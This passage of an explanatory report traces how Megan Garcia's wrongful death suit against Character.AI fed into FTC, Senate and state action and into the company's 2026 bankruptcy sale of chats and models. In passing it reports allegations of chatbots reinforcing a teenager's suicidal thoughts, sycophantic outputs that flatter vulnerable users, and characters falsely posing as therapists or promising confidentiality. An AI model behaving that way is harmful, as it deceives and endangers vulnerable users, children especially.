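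The effect of the parents' testimony is easier to document in Congress than at the FTC. Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His letters cited parents who had lost children, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025). In April 2026 the full Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, which was close to what Garcia had asked for. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* attributed the vote to the families' testimony. MLex reported that committee members expected the bill to be hard to get through Congress.

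### Studying before enforcing

Ferguson said in the FTC's announcement of the study that it was important to consider chatbots' effects on children while ensuring that the United States remained "a global leader" in the industry. The commissioners wrote in their resolution that they had to give AI "room to innovate", but that their interest in protecting consumers was greatest when those consumers were vulnerable, as children are.

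A study serves both aims in the short term because it doesn't commit the FTC to any action, which is also the main objection to it. Mondaq's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting As Companions*, written for businesses, pointed out that the inquiry "doesn't (yet) impose new rules". A company could answer every question fully without changing its chatbot.

In October 2025 Senators Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla urged the FTC to broaden its review and asked for a briefing by the end of the month. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff, cited Adam Raine's death and coverage of the Texas families' suit, but not Garcia's case. The FTC's questions already covered several of their requests, such as examining parental controls and designs that prolong conversations. But the senators also wanted companies to report safeguard failures to independent bodies and face "clear consequences"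 if they fail to protect minors, although a 6(b) study cannot impose penalties.

Ferguson defended the slower approach. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He hoped the findings would help legislators who were relying mostly on anecdotes and a few prominent cases. His argument is reasonable for cases in which the FTC would need to show that a chatbot's design is unfair. Holyoak had said in her April speech that unfairness cases must rest on "reliable empirical research", which the study might supply.

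That argument is less convincing for plain deception. If a character tells a teenager that it is a licensed psychologist, the FTC can establish that the claim is false without years of market research. It had already acted against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer", and the resolution does not stop it from bringing a similar case against a chatbot company while the study continues.

Its leaders have shown little interest in doing so. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews, because, in MLex's paraphrase, the original complaint "unduly burdened AI innovation". Meador told a privacy conference in spring 2026 that the FTC would rather respond to particular harms than tell companies how to run their businesses, according to Katten's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 IAPP Global Privacy Summit* (2026).

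### Progress by June 2026

As of June 23, 2026, the FTC had published no findings, and Ferguson was still describing enforcement against chatbot companies as something for later. MLex paraphrased him as saying that the companies were cooperating and that data was "already arriving". The original deadline was 45 days, so the FTC had probably given at least some companies more time. The FTC has published its resolution, a blank copy of the order and the covering letter, which contain none of the companies' answers.

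Ferguson expected to release the report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. That would be quick for the FTC, which he said usually takes about five years to complete a 6(b) study. Holyoak will not vote on the report, since the FTC's page for her statement now lists her as a former commissioner.

Plaintiffs and states had already acted. By June 2026, MLex had counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies and at least seven states with specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors. Ferguson said he had "respect" for a suit that Florida's attorney general had just announced against OpenAI.

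He also worried about publishing a report on an industry that had changed since the study began. Character.AI had already announced, in October 2025, that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

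## State lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy, October 2025 to December 2026

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, and limit their time on the app until then. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. The change did part of what Garcia had called for six weeks earlier, when she told senators that companies should keep everyone under 18 off companion chatbots.

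Character.AI presented the change as a safety measure in an announcement titled *Taking Bold Steps to Keep Teen Users Safe on Character.AI*. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, said that month that the company had to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes".

Lawsuits had probably also pushed the company to make safety changes. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, linked the changes to the families' cases, and the timing is consistent with that. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line and a notice after an hour of chatting. On December 12, 2024, three days after the Texas families sued, it announced that minors would see only characters its staff had reviewed. Paxton announced his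 investigation the same day, so it is hard to separate the families' influence from the regulators'.

The Kentucky Attorney General later argued that the 2025 limits had many gaps. They applied only to users who gave an age under 18, and children knew how to get around the company's new age checks. Researchers for the television programme *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age after the company had announced the limits. The new Stories feature still showed teenagers romantic and violent scenes between characters. Kentucky also objected that the company had made the changes voluntarily and could reverse them "at any time". This concern became more serious once the company was for sale.

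### The letter of December 2025

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 companies that had received the August letter. The new letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, was about "sycophantic" and delusional outputs. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, which is dangerous when a user is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

The attorneys general wanted more quality control and stronger safeguards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General, and this time they set a deadline of January 16, 2026. A letter cannot compel a company to act, so the deadline was mainly a warning that lawsuits might follow.

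The harms they listed included the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, a description that matches Sewell Setzer's death. As in August, it was one example among several, so it is weak evidence that Garcia's case prompted the letter.

The federal government, meanwhile, was trying to limit state AI rules, and President Trump signed an executive order on the subject that month. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, defended the states' power to regulate AI when he announced the letter. The law firm Kelley Drye (2026) expected attorneys general to keep looking for constitutional ways to regulate AI while they waited to see what the order would do. Ordinary consumer protection laws are one such way because they apply to every business, not just AI companies.

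### What Garcia's settlement left open

In early January 2026, Character Technologies agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's. The parties did not disclose the terms, including what Garcia received, whether the company promised to change anything, and whether she may discuss the agreement. The Florida court dismissed her case in October 2026, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

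Because the parties settled, no jury will decide whether Character.AI's design contributed to Sewell's death or whether Google shared responsibility for it. Judge Conway had left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and a court would now have to decide that in another case.

Jones also pointed out that it is still unknown whether the company's data includes Sewell's chats and whether the company trained its models on them. Nobody has said publicly whether the settlement dealt with Garcia's original requests about minors' data and the deletion of models.

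The settlement did not bind the states, because Garcia could give up only her own claims and those of her son's estate. Kentucky filed a lawsuit with many of the same allegations on January 8, the day after news of the settlement.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies and its two founders, but not Google, in Kentucky state court. The settlement almost certainly did not prompt the suit. Footnotes in the complaint show that his lawyers were consulting sources by October 2025, and the company had already given his office internal documents under a confidentiality agreement.

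Kentucky made five claims:

- The company deceived consumers about the app's safety and treated them unfairly, in breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act.
- It unfairly collected children's data and profited from it.
- It would break a new state privacy law, in force since January 1, 2026, if it kept collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.
- It violated other privacy protections in Kentucky's statutes and constitution.
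- It unjustly enriched itself through subscriptions and data.

Coleman asked for an injunction, the return of the company's gains and $2,000 for each willful violation of the Consumer Protection Act, a fifth of the maximum penalty under Texas's SCOPE Act. Anyone who broke the injunction would face a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

He did not have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death. His deception claim compared the company's assurances with what its product did. Noam Shazeer had said in January 2023 that Character.AI would be "helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". A year later the company's website said that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users". The company could answer that this was a goal, not a guarantee. Kentucky's stronger evidence may be in the internal documents, but much of it, including examples of chats and users'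 complaints, is blacked out in the public complaint. The month before, Character.AI said in a statement to *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

Kentucky's lawyers retold Garcia's case over ten consecutive paragraphs, citing her complaint page by page. They also cited app store reviews, which her lawyers had collected, as evidence that users took characters for real people. They described the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents sued in September 2025, and cited other families' suits. Coleman's office worked on the case with the firm Motley Rice, not with Garcia's lawyers.

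Kentucky used Garcia's allegations to support its own claims in court, which is much stronger evidence of her lawsuit's influence than a sentence in a joint letter. But the state could probably have sued without her case, because it also had the internal documents, a second death and published research to draw on.

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested in May that the suit, along with other state and federal inquiries, might signal a wave of enforcement. Kentucky's claims were still allegations in October 2026, when other states cited them in Character Technologies' bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, but a state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer protection laws. The state can collect penalties only through the bankruptcy process. Kentucky also sued the founders personally,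 and the company's bankruptcy does not automatically protect them.

### The bankruptcy and the states' investigation

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Colin Adams, who had succeeded Anand as chief executive, blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that, in a sworn declaration, he cited high legal costs, the company's struggle to make a profit and potential investors' worries about litigation. Garcia's suit was therefore one of several pressures on the company. Investors had once valued it at $1 billion, but it now reported assets of $50 million to $100 million.

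Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Two days after the filing, the office of Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that several states, including Illinois, "began investigating Character.AI following a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit". The lawsuit alleged that chatbots had drawn a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his suicide.

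Raoul's office did not name Garcia, but the description almost certainly refers to her. Kentucky identified her 2024 case as the first wrongful death suit against Character.AI. The Texas families also sued in 2024, but their children were alive, and Juliana Peralta's parents did not sue until 2025.

No other authority has connected its investigation to Garcia's case so directly. "Following" probably means more than "after", because an office explaining why it opened an investigation would have little reason to mention the lawsuit unless it had influenced the decision. However, Raoul's office published the statement two years after the event and did not say which other states it meant or when they began. The statement therefore supports the conclusion that Garcia's case helped start an investigation by Illinois and several other states, but not that it prompted all 46 states and territories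 to act.

Garcia does not appear to have commented publicly on the bankruptcy. Matthew Bergman, whose law center represented her and several other families, declined to comment when CNN asked.

### The dispute over users' chats

The company planned a Section 363 sale, a court-supervised sale of a bankrupt company's assets. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of claims against the old owner, which helps creditors because buyers pay more for assets without lawsuits attached. The planned sale also created a risk for the states that a new owner would acquire millions of private conversations without a duty to keep the old owner's promises.

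On October 14, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia said in a filed notice that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. They raised child safety, age checks and privacy, warned that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors, and reserved the right to object later. Texas and Florida did not join.

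As an example of what users had been told to expect, the states cited a test by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Texas had opened an investigation into the same kind of promise in August 2025.

Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology. The deal excluded users' chats, but many of the states objected to it too. A year earlier, Disney had ordered the company to remove Disney's characters, saying that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

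The larger dispute began on November 14, when the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the rest of the business. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. It would receive $350,000 if the company sold the business to another buyer. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the agreement did not limit how the buyer could use the data or pass it on.

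Forty-two attorneys general objected on November 20. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts and included IP addresses, location information and risk scores the company had assigned to some users. Of those accounts, 2.1 million were registered to minors, but children probably held more, since a child could register as an adult.

The attorneys general argued that state law barred the company from selling personal information, above all sensitive chats and chats users had written as minors. They also said that a buyer would have to provide the safeguards that consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they accused the company of breaking its promise to users.

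Their most far-reaching request was that Judge Brendan Shannon exclude both sensitive data and the models trained on it. A company can delete a child's chats and still profit from a model trained on them, and that model may even reproduce personal details. The attorneys general cited FTC orders requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Garcia had raised the same remedy in 2024, but the FTC had used it before she sued, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the states took the idea from her.

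Excluding the models from the sale might also make the platform worth much less to creditors, because the models are a large part of what a buyer wants. Separating lawful training data from unlawful data could be difficult, although the states said the company had told its proposed buyer that it kept records of each model's data sources and the consents that applied. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale and examine those records first.

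At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on the sale of personal data. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), the role covers any sale involving accounts, chats or AI assets. The United States Trustee, a federal official who oversees bankruptcy cases, chose data privacy expert Lucy Thomson on November 18, less than two weeks before the auction. She can recommend conditions on a sale, but the judge decides whether to impose them.

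Shannon let Smirks and Pangs open the auction despite the states' objection, but required the company to reveal who was backing it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

### The auction result

On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform and that Disney would get its license. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) valued the winning bid at more than $32 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) gave the lower figure of $24.7 million because it counted only cash. According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), the rest of the bid, about $7 million or more,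 was not cash. Disney's $20 million is separate, which brings the two deals to more than $52 million.

The company also said that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts "or their associated data." It denied that it was selling to a data buyer, saying that information would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. That is a fair point for adults who want to keep their characters and chat histories, and the company had said it would wind the platform down if no sale went through. But the announced terms meet only some of the states' demands.

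| What the states wanted | What the company announced |
|---|---|
| No sale of children's chats | Under-18 accounts and their data will not transfer |
| No sale of other sensitive chats | Existing users' chat histories will transfer |
| No sale of models trained on sensitive data | The sale includes the AI models |
| Binding safeguards on the new owner | The buyer is "committed to" high safety and privacy standards |

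Even the promise about children is incomplete. The attorneys general wanted to protect chats that users wrote as minors. Someone who joined at 15 in 2023 would be an adult by December 2026, and the company did not say whether that person's old chats would transfer. It also did not explain how it would find children who had registered as adults.

Both deals still needed Shannon's approval. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) listed the sale hearing for December 3 and 4, but the court moved it to December 7 and 8. If Shannon approved the deals, the company expected to complete them around December 31. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, could buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs did not.
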